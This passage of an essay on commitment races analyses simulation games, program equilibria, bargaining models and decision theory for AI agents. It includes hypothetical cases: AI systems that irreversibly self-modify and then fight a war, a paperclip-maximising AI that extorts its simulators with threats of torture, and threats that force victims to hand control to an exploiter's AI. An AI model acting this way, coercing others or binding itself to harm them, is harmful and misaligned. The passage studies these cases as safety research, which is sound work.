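In all these examples, the simulation reveals the exact move, even if the simulated player picks it at random. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, studied AI systems that use a source of randomness the simulator cannot copy, so the simulator learns only the probability of each move. If a robot plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, simulating it gives no useful information.

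This undoes the benefit in the simplest trust game. Suppose Alice and Bob each gain 20 if she trusts his robot and it cooperates. If the robot defects, she loses 100 and he gains 100. Simulating the robot first reduces her payoff by 2. A robot that cooperates 99% of the time is still worth trusting, so Bob has no reason to send one that always cooperates. He can lower the rate to about 83.3%, where trusting the robot gives Alice an average of zero. Once she has run the simulation, she will trust any robot above that rate, because she has lost the 2 whether or not she trusts it. But she can foresee that Bob will leave her no gain to make up for the 2, so she does not simulate, and the outcome is the same as if simulation were impossible. Like the demand for 9, Bob's 83.3% robot offers the other side barely enough to prevent a refusal.

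Kovařík and colleagues prove that this kind of simulation cannot benefit both players in any game where the simulated player sees the simulator's move before acting and never chooses a response that is needlessly bad for both. It can benefit both if Alice has a good intermediate option. Suppose she can trust the robot partially, so that each player gains 10 if it cooperates, while she loses 25 and Bob gains 25 if it defects. She then prefers full trust to partial trust only if the robot cooperates at least 75/85 of the time, or about 88.2%. Bob earns much more from full trust, so he has reason to keep the robot at that rate, where full trust is worth about 5.9 to Alice, more than the 2 she gives up by looking. In the resulting equilibrium, which leaves both players better off, Bob mostly sends this robot and occasionally sends one that always defects, while Alice sometimes looks and sometimes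 gives partial trust without looking.

Unpredictable randomness also solves the password problem, since a simulation cannot reveal a password that a random device has yet to generate.

### Watching a simulation together

In the games discussed so far, only one player could simulate the other. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) considers two AI agents who watch a simulation of themselves playing a Prisoner's Dilemma before they play it. A single simulation does not help them. Because the simulated agents had no simulation to watch, agents who have watched one know that they are real and that nobody will react to their moves, so they defect.

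The outcome can change if the simulated agents also watch a simulation, whose agents watch another, and so on. Each attempt to start a new simulation fails with some small probability, which keeps the chain finite. If that probability is 1%, the chain has 99 simulations on average. An agent that has watched a simulation can then no longer tell whether it is real or is itself simulated and being watched by another pair of agents, and the chance that it is real is 1%.

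Suppose both agents cooperate unless they have seen a defection, in which case they defect. With the payoffs from Dai's example, a real agent that defects gains 1, because it gets 6 instead of 5. If the agent is in a simulation, the agents watching it will defect, and so will every pair above them, up to the real agents, who get 1 instead of 5. With a 99% chance of being in a simulation, defecting therefore loses 0.99 × 4 − 0.01 × 1 = 3.95 on average. This assumes that simulated agents care only about what happens in the real world.

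Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that this set-up is strategically equivalent to repeating the game indefinitely, in the sense that the same strategies give the same expected payoffs. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round, and the real game to the last. The folk theorem therefore applies, provided the chain is likely enough to continue. In the demand game, the possible equilibria include an even split, a split of 9 and 1, and a wasteful split of 2 each.

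Agents can thus use the device to extort as well as to cooperate. Kovarik and colleagues give an example in which one agent must let the other exploit it whenever the number of simulations below them is a multiple of ten. They expect that in practice players would use such a device only if it made all of them better off. That condition would rule out payoffs of 9 and 1 if the players would otherwise split evenly, but not if they would otherwise clash.

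### Programs that read each other

In a program game, each player submits a computer program that plays on its behalf and can read the other player's program. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs in which neither player could gain by submitting a different program.

The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed such games in 2004, building on work from the 1980s. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players can submit a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the player who deviated gets at most 1 instead of 5. The drawback is that the code must match exactly, so the program also defects against one that would behave the same way but is written slightly differently.

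A more flexible program could respond to the other program's behaviour by simulating it and copying its move. But if both players submit this program, the first simulates the second, which simulates the first, and neither ever produces a move. In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed having the program cooperate immediately with some small probability, and otherwise simulate and copy. If that probability is 1%, the chain of simulations ends after about 100 levels on average. The last program cooperates, and each program above it copies that move. Against an opponent that always defects, the same program defects 99% of the time.

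Programs can also reason about each other without running each other. *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy*, a forum post, discusses FairBot, a program that cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots cooperate. The post contrasts FairBot with RaifBot, which defects only if it can prove that the other program will defect. Two RaifBots defect, even though RaifBot's rule looks more generous. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both self-fulfilling predictions, and the programs reach whichever one they try to prove.

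In the demand game, the players have to settle on one of many such outcomes. Suppose S submits a program that demands 5 if R's program is its intended partner, and 10 otherwise. If R submits that partner, both get 5, and neither could do better by switching programs, because the other player's program would then demand 10. The same construction works for a pair of programs that demand 9 and 1. But if S submits its program from the 5–5 pair and R submits its program from the 9–1 pair, neither program meets its intended partner. Both then demand 10, and both players get nothing, as they would if they had chosen incompatible demands directly.

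*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) extends the approach to players with secrets. In its example, one country offers to divide a disputed territory without knowing how strong the other country's army is. If it thinks a strong army is unlikely, it may offer so little that a strong opponent prefers war. The second country could let inspectors see its army, but they would also discover a weak point that the first country could attack. DiGiovanni and Clifton let each side submit a commitment device that determines its action and whether it discloses anything, based on the other side's device. The second country can then submit a device that reveals its strength only if the first country's device will carry out a particular peaceful settlement.

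DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem for these games. Any feasible set of payoffs can be an equilibrium if it gives each player at least what that player could secure while the others were punishing it. This includes every efficient settlement that meets that condition, where efficient means that no player could do better without another doing worse. They also extend Oesterheld's program to handle private information and still halt. But the devices do not determine which settlement to aim for, and they warn that cooperation could still fail if the players aim for different settlements.

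### Thinking time and the timing of commitments

The simulation games capture two parts of Kokotajlo's informal argument: an agent predicts its rival, and it gives way to the demand it finds. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that a simulator always best-responds to what it learns, and they acknowledge that this limits where their results apply. Their model excludes an agent that could discover that its rival demands 9 and still demand 5.

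Their model also leaves out limited thinking time. A player who incurs the cost *c* gets a complete and perfectly accurate prediction, and cannot stop partway through the simulation with a rough idea of the answer. In program games, the programs that sustain cooperation run for as long as they need, and the players face no deadline that might make them submit a program before they have thought it through.

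Players in a program game also can't choose when to commit. Each submits a program without seeing the other's, and the programs read each other only after both are submitted. So neither player can submit early to make the other adapt, or wait to see what the other submits.

The model in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* comes closer, because its players commit one after another and each commitment can depend on the others. In one example, a player who owns a coin can hand it over or keep it, and the other player can then trigger a nuclear war that destroys both. The threat of war is not credible unless the other player can commit to it. If that player commits first to war unless given the coin, the owner hands it over, but the threat fails if the owner has already committed to keeping the coin whatever happens.

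Going first is generally an advantage in that model, but the rules fix who goes first. In a commitment race, the agents settle the order themselves by deciding when to stop learning about each other and commit. If both stop early, they can clash like the players who submitted mismatched programs.

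## Why does racing to commit end badly, and what would a solution have to achieve?

Two agents are about to divide 10 units. Each can lock in a demand for 6 or wait, and must choose before learning anything about the other. If both wait, they split the units evenly. If only one commits, the other sees the demand and takes the remaining 4. If both commit, the demands add up to 12 and neither agent gets anything. The first number in each cell is the first agent's payoff.

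| | Second agent waits | Second agent locks in 6 |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent waits** | 5, 5 | 4, 6 |
| **First agent locks in 6** | 6, 4 | 0, 0 |

In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni imagines two AI systems in this position. Each can bind a successor to demand 60% of a contested resource, but neither can immediately verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before they find out. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict between AI systems, published the agenda in 2026.

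### How often the agents clash

As in Chicken, the race has two stable outcomes in which one agent commits and the other waits. But the agents have no way to settle who should wait. If they are alike and reason alike, the natural prediction is the symmetric equilibrium, in which each commits with the same probability *p*.

Suppose the other agent commits with probability *p*. Committing earns 6 if the other agent waits and nothing otherwise, which averages 6(1 − *p*). Waiting earns 5 if the other agent waits and 4 if it commits, which averages 5 − *p*. An agent will randomise only if the two options are equally good, which happens when *p* is 1/5. Both agents then commit 4% of the time (1/5 × 1/5), and each expects 4.8 units, compared with the 5 each would get if both waited.

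If the demand is instead 9, a lone committer gets 9 and leaves the other agent 1, so committing averages 9(1 − *p*) and waiting averages 5 − 4*p*. The two averages are equal when *p* is 4/5. The agents then clash 64% of the time, and each expects only 1.8 units. For any demand *d* between 5 and 10, the same reasoning gives a commitment probability of (*d* − 5)/5 and an average payoff of *d*(10 − *d*)/5.

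| Demand | Chance that each agent commits | Chance of a clash | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20% | 4% | 4.8 |
| 7 | 40% | 16% | 4.2 |
| 8 | 60% | 36% | 3.2 |
| 9 | 80% | 64% | 1.8 |

Greedier demands make committing more rewarding and waiting less so. If its rival locks in 9, an agent that waits gets only 1 unit more than it would from a clash. The agent therefore does better to lock in 9 itself, even if it thinks the rival has a 75% chance of doing the same, because it can expect 2.25 units from committing and 2 from waiting.

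In equilibrium, each agent correctly estimates how often the other commits, but agents in a hurry may get this wrong. An agent demanding 6 should commit whenever it thinks the other is less than 20% likely to commit. If both agents guess 10%, both will commit and clash.

When agents predict each other correctly, making a clash more destructive can also leave them slightly better off on average. Suppose a clash destroys 5 units that each agent already owned. Each then commits only 10% of the time, they clash 1% of the time, and they average 4.9, slightly more than when a clash was less destructive. But if they misjudge each other and clash as a result, they lose more.

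The agents may also know too little about what they are dividing. Suppose the total is equally likely to be 10 units or 5, and an agent that waits will find out which. Against a rival that waits, waiting earns an average of 3.75. Committing to a demand for 9 earns 9 if the total is 10 and nothing if it is 5, for an average of 4.5. The agent therefore commits, even though there is an even chance that its demand will waste everything. Kokotajlo had this sort of haste in mind when he argued that agents would commit before they had learned enough.

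### What economists' models add

In these examples, the demand was fixed. Economists have let negotiators choose their demands since *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (Crawford, 1982) turned Schelling's argument into a formal model. In that model, each negotiator announces a demand, then privately learns how hard it would be to back down. If backing down is unlikely to be prohibitively hard, every equilibrium carries some risk of disagreement.

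Being able to back down most of the time does not make negotiators less dangerous, as a simplified model shows. Suppose two negotiators are dividing 10 units, and each one's commitment holds 30% of the time. If only one commitment holds, that negotiator gets its demand and the other gets the rest. If neither holds, they split the units evenly. When both demand 5, both get 5. But if one raises its demand to 10, there is a 21% chance that only its commitment holds and it gets everything, and a 9% chance that both hold and it gets nothing. The rest of the time it still gets 5. Its average is 5.6, so it gains by demanding more. The other negotiator can work this out too, and if both demand 10, each averages only 4.55.

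In this game, the negotiators are no longer tempted to abandon the even split once commitments hold at least half the time. Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, found the same threshold in a variant of Crawford's model. If commitments hold less than half the time, every equilibrium carries a risk of disagreement. If they hold more often than that, the negotiators can settle peacefully, but they can also end up in an equilibrium with incompatible demands. In that equilibrium, they lose everything more often as their commitments become more reliable.

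Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008), in *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining*, showed that a small cost of making a commitment removes the peaceful possibility. If a rival has committed to 5, an agent will get 5 whether or not it commits, so it may as well avoid the cost. The rival then has no reason to stop at 5, because it faces an uncommitted agent. When each commitment holds with a probability *q* below 1, the only outcome that survives this kind of reasoning is that both sides demand everything and clash with probability *q*², which is 81% if commitments hold 90% of the time.

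If commitments never fail, three outcomes remain. In two of them one side takes everything, and in the third a clash is very likely. The third resembles the race above with a demand of 10, where both agents are certain to commit according to the formula. An earlier paper, *Disagreement and Authority* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2007), concludes that the only workable alternative to costly conflict is to give one party strong authority over the other.

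Other models give more hopeful results. Dutta found that disagreement can vanish if, before deciding whether to back down, both negotiators learn with slight error how much each would lose by doing so. A greedy demand then backfires, because it leaves the opponent so little that they are more likely to stand firm. A later model, in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023), lets negotiators who clash try again in another round. They agree at once if they would never stick to a plan that both would rather replace.

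Negotiators also agree immediately in the model in Miettinen and Perea's *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* (2015), where they take turns making offers and every commitment lapses at the end of the round. Miettinen and Perea warn that losses would return if commitments carried over into later rounds.

When more than two parties bargain, the outcome depends heavily on whether the others can reach a deal without a holdout. Miettinen and Vanberg (2024), in *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining*, found that if everyone must consent, there is always an equilibrium in which all parties make extreme demands and agreement comes late. If a deal needs the consent of all but one, the delay disappears, because whoever proposes the deal leaves out the party with the largest demand. Two agents can't avoid delay this way, because a deal between them needs both to consent.

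An agent that commits by irreversibly rewriting its own code may have none of these ways out, because its commitment does not lapse or get harder to keep, and there may be no next round. Its situation is closer to Ellingsen and Miettinen's case than to the more optimistic ones.

People do better than the pessimistic models predict. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) had pairs of participants divide 12 euros, with 2 euros for the proposer and nothing for the responder if they failed to agree. When only the responder could commit, a self-interested responder should have demanded 10 euros, but responders committed to about half or a little more. When both could commit simultaneously, both settled on about half, and in the later rounds they lost almost nothing to disagreement. Chlaß and Miettinen attribute this mainly to reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity,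 which a best-responding agent lacks.

### How well-meant commitments clash

The participants also had an obvious fair target, half of the 12 euros, but fair-minded agents do not always have one. Suppose two agents are dividing 10 units, and agent A can use all of them but agent B can use only 5. Two well-known fairness rules would divide the units differently.

The Nash bargaining solution picks the division that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. Here, that division gives A and B 5 each, for a product of 25. B's limited capacity doesn't change the result, because if 5 each was the right answer when B could use everything, it should still be right after some divisions that nobody was going to choose become useless.

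The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope to get, which is 10 for A and 5 for B. With 10 units to divide, the largest possible fraction is two thirds, so A gets 6.67 and B gets 3.33. On this view, B should get less because it has less at stake.

| | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| **Nash solution** | 5 | 5 |
| **Kalai-Smorodinsky solution** | 6.67 | 3.33 |

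Now suppose each agent commits to resisting unfair treatment, but A judges fairness by the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule and B by the Nash rule. A will fight anyone who offers it less than 6.67 units, and B will fight anyone who offers it less than 5. Their demands total 11.67 units, 1.67 more than the 10 available, so they fight and lose all 10, even though neither set out to exploit anyone.

Kokotajlo gives a more dramatic version in *The Commitment Races problem*. Two AI systems think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish bullies heavily. One counts any demand above the Nash solution as bullying, and the other counts any demand above the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Many years later they meet and fight an all-out war that neither can call off.

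The two rules do not always produce incompatible demands. If A follows the Nash rule and B the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, A asks for 5 and B for 3.33, which leaves 1.67 units over. If both agents can use all 10 units, both rules give an even split. So two agents that chose different rules before knowing their positions would conflict only in lopsided cases, and in only half of those if each agent were equally likely to be in either position. Conflict is more likely if each agent looks at its own position first and then finds the rule that favours it more convincing.

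Better theory might not lead the agents to agree either, since economists who model the struggle to commit have arrived at different rules. Tatur's *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* shows that when commitments are very likely to fail, the outcome approaches a generalised form of the Nash solution. Dutta's 2023 model leads instead to a rule that Kalai proposed in 1977, which fixes the ratio of the two sides' gains. Agents could also agree on a rule but disagree about the facts, since B has an incentive to insist that it could use 8 units.

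Kokotajlo points out that an agent has the same reason to commit early to resisting exploitation as to exploiting others, so defensive commitments do not remove the pressure to commit quickly.

### Why not make the commitment conditional?

Several commenters on Kokotajlo's post thought the agents in his example had simply made their commitments too rigid. An agent could hold to its demand unless it learned something it had not known when it committed, or met a particular kind of agent.

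Kokotajlo replied that somebody still has to choose the exceptions, and an agent may need to think for a very long time to find the right ones. While it is thinking, it may realise that a certain type of rival will threaten it whatever it does. A best-responding agent will then add an exception for that type, which amounts to giving in. The agent is therefore under pressure to commit early to a list of exceptions.

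Another commenter suggested that agents could leave most of the thinking for later by committing to a procedure. When they met, they would first agree on a description of the situation and then apply an accepted bargaining rule to it, so they could use everything they had learned in the meantime. But they would still need to accept overlapping sets of rules and procedures, which the commenter agreed left a smaller version of the original problem. Kokotajlo thought the commitment might be reasonable but wanted a stronger reason to believe it was safe, because other commitments that had seemed good to him had turned out to be dangerous.

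The same commenter then proposed an agent that keeps to its procedure unless the other side gives it reasons that convince a trusted part of its own reasoning. Kokotajlo liked this, provided the trusted part was neither a bully nor a coward. That part would have to reason about principles instead of about what would benefit the agent most given the other side's commitments. A rival might also leave no time for such reasoning. Someone else in the discussion observed that a seller can announce that an offer will expire if the buyer thinks about it for more than a moment, so the buyer can use only the answers it has already worked out.

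The most natural exception is a promise to back down if the demands conflict. Suppose each agent commits to demanding 6, but also to withdrawing and taking what is left if the other side has a fixed demand that conflicts with its own. If both withdraw, they split the units evenly. Two agents with this exception therefore get 5 each, which seems to resolve the conflict.

But an agent could drop the clause and lock in 9. Its rival then sees the conflict, withdraws and takes 1. If both drop the clause and demand 9, both get nothing. These are the payoffs of the race with a demand of 9, and an agent with the clause is in the same position as an agent that waits. DiGiovanni makes the same point about the two systems that each demand 60%. Each might leave its own commitment unconditional because it expects a rival that knows it will back down to demand more.

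Conditional commitments, such as the programs that cooperate only with an intended partner, are still useful once agents are aiming at the same outcome, but agents in a commitment race have not settled on a shared outcome.

### Six requirements

These failures suggest what a solution would have to achieve. It should meet at least the following requirements.

1. Committing early against the agent must not pay. If a rival gets more by locking in a demand before it has learned about the agent, it has a reason to race. The clause about backing down fails here.

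2. Meeting an agent that committed in ignorance must not be ruinous. Some rivals will have fixed their demands before they knew anything about the agent or its policy, and nothing it does now can deter them. Losing a share of 10 units to such a rival is tolerable, but a war might not be.

3. The agents may have different ideas of fairness. A and B could each defend their rule in good faith, so a solution that works only when everyone has the same rule in mind would leave them fighting.

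4. Learning must remain possible. Kokotajlo tells of a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. Had she been able to bind herself to any threat she liked, she would have been stuck with a toddler's judgement. An agent should be able to correct its early mistakes, including mistakes about bargaining.

5. Each side must want to adopt the solution on its own, and in time. An agreement that both agents will wait would raise their payoffs from 4.8 to 5, but each could then get 6 by breaking it. DiGiovanni notes that even a change that would benefit everyone may fail to attract the parties one by one, because each may fear that its willingness to take part will encourage the others to bargain harder. And a solution is no use if the agents adopt it after a conflict has started, or after they have made commitments that rule it out.

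6. A rival that simulates the agent must not find a loophole. Suppose the agent refuses all demands above 5 but has no rule about fees. A rival with a good enough simulation could try out thousands of proposals in private until it found that a demand for 5 plus a "handling fee" of 4 went through.

A remedy can be useful without meeting all six requirements. Safe Pareto improvements, for instance, are meant to leave every party at least as well off without settling what is fair. But a remedy may meet one requirement by failing another.

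### Deterring some rivals and surviving others

The goal of making early commitment unprofitable conflicts most clearly with the goal of avoiding ruinous clashes with rivals that committed without knowing the agent's policy. Both depend on how the agent responds to a demand that is already fixed. An agent that always gives in to a fixed demand for 9 avoids every clash but rewards rivals for committing. An agent that always refuses deters rivals that know its policy but clashes with every rival that committed without knowing it.

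How much this matters depends on how common the ignorant rivals are and how bad a clash is. Let *q* be the share of ignorant rivals, who act like the stubborn ones in the earlier calculation, and let the rest respond to the agent's policy. But now the agent also loses *L* units that it already had whenever there is a clash. Always conceding still gets it 1, while always refusing gets it an average of 5(1 − *q*) − *Lq*. Refusing is better only if *q* is less than 4/(5 + *L*).

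| Loss from a clash, beyond going without a share | Refusing is better if ignorant rivals make up less than |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80% |
| 15 | 20% |
| 95 | 4% |
| 395 | 1% |

Stubbornness can be a reasonable policy if a failed deal leads only to no deal. But if failure leads to a war that destroys many times what was in dispute, stubbornness is a bad policy even when only a small minority of rivals are ignorant. Refusing only some of the time gives intermediate results, with less damage from ignorant rivals but less deterrence of the others.

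If the agent conceded only to rivals that really did commit in ignorance, rivals would have a reason to stay ignorant. A rival could decide to learn nothing about the agent, lock in a demand for 9, and truthfully say that it had not known whom it would meet. If most agents give in, this demand is a good bet *ex ante*, judged before the rival learns what it is facing, even though it can turn out terribly *ex post*, judged afterwards.

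The philosopher Derek Parfit told a story in 1984 that has the same structure. Two people share a desert island, and each can see what kind of person the other is. One has a bomb that could destroy the island and always carries out threats, and so forces the other to work as a slave. The slave gets free by becoming someone who visibly ignores all threats, which makes threats pointless. One day the bomb's owner forgets about this change and threatens to set off the bomb unless the former slave hands over a coconut. The former slave ignores the threat, the owner carries it out, and both die.

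Parfit thought it had been rational to become a person who ignores threats, since the benefit was large and the risk small, but he did not think this made it rational to ignore the last threat. The disposition deterred the owner for as long as the owner remembered it. When the owner forgot and made a threat, the other person ignored it, and both died.

### Does any decision theory meet the requirements?

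Wei Dai, who had raised the problem of stupid winners in 2009, doubted that any known decision theory could deal with commitment races. In the discussion under *The Commitment Races problem*, he wrote that he had thought about the problem on and off since then without much progress, and that others who had worked on it seemed stuck at about the same place.

An agent that follows causal decision theory gives in to any demand it knows is fixed. An agent that follows evidential decision theory picks the act it would be most glad to learn it had chosen, so it also gives in if the demand stays the same whatever it does. Both standard theories therefore give rivals a reason to commit early.

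An updateless agent can refuse threats, but its policy is only as good as the beliefs it started from. Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once. A commenter suggested that such an agent could wait until a threat arrives, then ask what it would have committed to if it had considered the situation earlier with its present intelligence. Kokotajlo replied that this question has no clear meaning until someone decides how much of the agent's present knowledge to include. If the agent keeps the knowledge that such threats are common and fixed, it will conclude that it should have planned to give in, but if it sets aside too much knowledge, it will follow policies that now look foolish.

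Dai was responding partly to Yudkowsky, who had argued in the same discussion that sensible agents would refuse greedy demands often enough to make them unprofitable. Dai did not know how to turn that reasoning into even an informal decision theory, and he was unsure that a solution of that kind existed. He suggested that the best agents can do might be to try to win the races as cleverly as possible, or to mix racing with trade and cooperation. He called the problem "a fundamental challenge to decision theory" and wanted readers to know that it involved more than getting AI systems to do something already understood. Yudkowsky agreed that there was a basic structural issue he did not know how to resolve, and said he had been describing properties that a solution should have.

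Kokotajlo partly agreed with Dai. He thought there might be no simple algorithm, like causal, evidential or updateless decision theory, that would do well among many different agents who can learn about each other and make binding commitments. He also thought most people might outperform the best such algorithm. He still hoped this was wrong, but he concluded that researchers should also consider agents that nobody would describe as following a decision theory, such as a wise and virtuous person with plenty of time and good tools.

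He also suggested an agent that maximises its expected payoff but tests every option it considers for exploitation, and refuses any that it recognises as letting itself be exploited. A reliable test would make early commitment against the agent unprofitable. But a rival could search a simulation of the agent for a form of exploitation that the test misses. Kokotajlo replied that the test could treat any proposal found this way as exploitation, which would leave the agent exposed only if it did not know that the rival had simulated it.

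That agent would still do badly against rivals that had committed in ignorance. Another commenter argued that a rival could reason the same way as the agent and commit to never compromising. Kokotajlo answered that such a rival would not be exploiting the agent, because it would gain nothing. But he accepted that the agent might suffer badly, and that if enough rivals were like this, resisting exploitation might not be worthwhile.

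Even so, he was fairly optimistic. He argued that people have long faced similar situations and have developed customs and ideas of fairness that mostly prevent conflict. He expected capable AI systems to manage better than people do.

Dai thought people were bad at this, since they give in to bluffs and governments often negotiate with terrorists. AI systems that learned from humans or deferred to them might be no better. He also thought the losers could fare much worse than exploited people do today. A human exploiter has to keep its victims alive and working and worry about revolt, but a sufficiently powerful threat could force victims to build an AI system that served the exploiter and then hand everything over to it. Kokotajlo agreed that systems that deferred to people would bargain about as well as those people. He thought much of the risk of a truly terrible conflict came from this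 possibility, and much of the rest from people building best-responding agents, knowingly or not.

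## Can an agent protect itself by looking less or deciding sooner?

A best-responding agent gives way only to demands it has learned about, so it could protect itself by not looking. A commenter on *The Commitment Races problem* suggested that a driver in Chicken could wear a blindfold. An opponent would then gain nothing by throwing out the steering wheel, and if both drivers wore blindfolds, neither would have a reason to throw out their wheel.

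The commenter also imagined adding a laser scanner that beeps if the other car has swerved. The driver could then react to the other car's path without learning anything about its steering wheel. Kokotajlo doubted that this would end the commitment race. He thought a driver with only a blindfold would beat one who also had a scanner. If each driver expects the other to bring a scanner, both may go without one and crash.

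Kokotajlo also pointed out that an agent that declines to simulate its rival does not stop the rival from simulating it. He therefore saw refusing to look as a kind of commitment, in which the agent binds itself to act on what it already believes and hopes that its rival will notice this and adjust.

The result then depends on those beliefs. Suppose a blindfolded agent in the demand game believes that its rival can see its demand and will adapt to it with probability *p*, and that otherwise the rival is blindfolded too and will demand 5. The agent is in the same position as R facing an S that looks with probability *p*, so it demands 9 whenever *p* is above 5/9. If two blindfolded agents each believe *p* is 60%, both will demand 9 and get nothing.

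### Bargaining by prediction alone

Not looking protects an agent more in acausal bargaining, where the agents cannot communicate and know of each other only by prediction. The usual example is two AI systems too far apart to exchange signals. Each might want something done in the other's part of the universe and be willing to do something in return. Each would have to simulate the other to find out whether it would keep its side of the bargain. Kokotajlo leaves open whether such bargaining will ever happen.

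In acausal bargaining, unlike ordinary bargaining, a threatener can't send its victim a message. The victim learns of the threat only by simulating the threatener, so an agent that simulates nobody receives no threats or offers.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), a forum post about artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), illustrates the danger with a story. A peaceful civilisation simulates worlds in which its history went differently, and in one of them it finds an AI system that wants only to make paperclips. The system has worked out that somebody may be simulating it, and it threatens to simulate its observers one day and torture them unless they make paperclips too. The observers check its code and find that it would carry out the threat. Switching off the simulation doesn't help, because a similar system may exist somewhere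 else, so they give in.

According to the post, the observers' mistake was to look before committing to refuse. If they had made themselves unable to concede before running any simulation, the paperclip system would have had nothing to gain by threatening them.

### Committing before simulating

If both sides take this advice, their commitments may be incompatible. According to the post, though, each agent can think about what to commit to for as long as it likes, provided it finishes before it simulates anyone and before its reasoning becomes too long for others to simulate and learn what it committed to. With that much time, the post argues, capable agents should choose commitments that roughly fit together.

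Their commitments might still overlap slightly, so the post adds a rule for that case. Suppose two sides are dividing a pie and each has committed to taking 51%. Each destroys anything the other takes beyond 49%, plus another 0.5% of the pie from the other's share for every 1% by which its own share falls short of 51%. Each loss makes the loser punish the other a little more, but the penalties level off with both sides at 47%.

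The same rule gives the following results for other demands.

| Each side demands | Each side ends up with |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 51% | 47% |
| 55% | 35% |
| 60% | 20% |
| 65% | 5% |

Each extra 1% that both sides demand leaves each of them 3% worse off. That is a large loss, but in the demand game any overlap between their demands leaves both with nothing.

The extra penalty is meant to discourage gambling. If each side only cut the other back to 49%, either could demand 70% without risk. It would get 70% if the other asked for only 30%, and 49% otherwise.

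The post's author soon became less confident, and in a note at the top dated 13 April 2025 gave the solution a 75% chance of working. The concern was that an agent working out what to commit to might accidentally imagine its rival accurately enough to learn of a threat, and so be influenced by it before committing.

Three days later, the author reported a "potentially fatal flaw". Suppose an agent has committed to refusing greedy demands, but adds an exception for rivals that fixed their demands before they could have known about the exception. In the demand game, the agent then gets 1 unit instead of nothing from such a rival that demanded 9. But conceding to ignorant rivals makes hasty, ignorant commitment a winning strategy again, so the race returns, even though the exception covers only rivals that weren't influenced by it. The author kept only the weaker claim that the rule for overlaps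 can stop a small mismatch from becoming a disaster.

A commenter had already suggested why agents might do better to refuse such rivals too. Somebody decided to turn the rival into an object that only repeats a demand, and refusing the demand punishes that decision. The trick also becomes less convincing as more agents try it, as with the agents in the 2009 discussion that rewrote themselves to look simple. The author thought this might be right, but a refusal can deter a simple agent only if that agent can foresee it, and it may be unable to simulate the more complex agent that refuses. The author tentatively suggested that the complex agent's decision might rest on simpler reasoning, which the simple agent could also follow.

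### Postponing thoughts about hostile agents

Kokotajlo has suggested a less drastic approach, in which an agent keeps learning about the world but puts off thinking about what hostile agents might do until it has found and adopted a good way of bargaining. In the demand game, S could study mathematics and the uses of the 10 units, and settle on a policy, before considering what R was likely to demand.

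Unlike a complete blindfold, this would let an agent correct most of its early mistakes. But the subjects overlap, because an agent that studies bargaining in general will soon notice that a rival who expects it to give way has reason to demand 9, and that may be almost everything a simulation of R would reveal. The agent also has to adopt the rule before it learns too much, and Kokotajlo says only that things might "mostly work out fine" if agents are smart enough to do so.

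An agent could also think less about everything and commit sooner. If that gave it an advantage, its rivals would want to think even less, and all of them would race to commit with as little thought as possible. Wei Dai saw a possible way to avoid this race in a remark from the 2009 discussion that an agent's decision to use less computing power may be correlated with its opponents' decisions to do the same. An agent that takes this into account cannot assume that it alone will commit early.

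The race with a demand for 6 shows how much correlation this takes. Suppose the rival reasons enough like the agent to make the same choice with probability *c*, and otherwise waits. If the agent waits, the rival waits too, and the agent gets 5. If the agent commits, it gets 6 when the rival waits and nothing when the rival also commits, for an average of 6(1 − *c*). Waiting is better when *c* is above 1/6. With a demand for 9, *c* has to be above 4/9. An agent that follows causal decision theory would ignore the correlation and commit, because its choice doesn't cause the rival's.

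Dai thought it would be "really hairy" to use such reasoning to decide how long to let AI systems think before they made commitments. He preferred to study how people work through confusing problems like this one and teach AI systems to do the same, so that they could help find the answer.

### Agent Simulates Predictor

Agent Simulates Predictor is a puzzle that shows how extra computing power can hurt an agent. It is a variant of Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the original problem, an agent can take both an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box, or only the closed box. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. Agents that take only the closed box therefore tend to leave with $1 million, and those that take both with $1,000.

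In Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent has much more computing power than the predictor. It can run the predictor's procedure and find out what is in the closed box before choosing. Whatever it finds, taking both boxes looks $1,000 better than taking only the closed one. The predictor can't simulate the agent, but it can work out by general reasoning that an agent like this will take both boxes, so it leaves the closed box empty and the agent gets $1,000. A weaker agent that couldn't calculate the prediction might have taken only the closed box and got $1 million.

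*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* credits the puzzle to Gary Drescher and a formal model of it to Vladimir Slepnev, who also devised the 10-dollar game. It describes two versions in which the agent and the predictor are programs that search for mathematical proofs. The agent looks for a proof that one of its options leads to $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then each lower payoff in turn. It takes the first option for which it finds a proof.

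In the version where the agent succeeds, it reasons from stronger axioms than the predictor and can prove that the predictor's reasoning is sound. It therefore proves that taking only the closed box leads to $1 million, finds no proof of anything better, and takes only that box.

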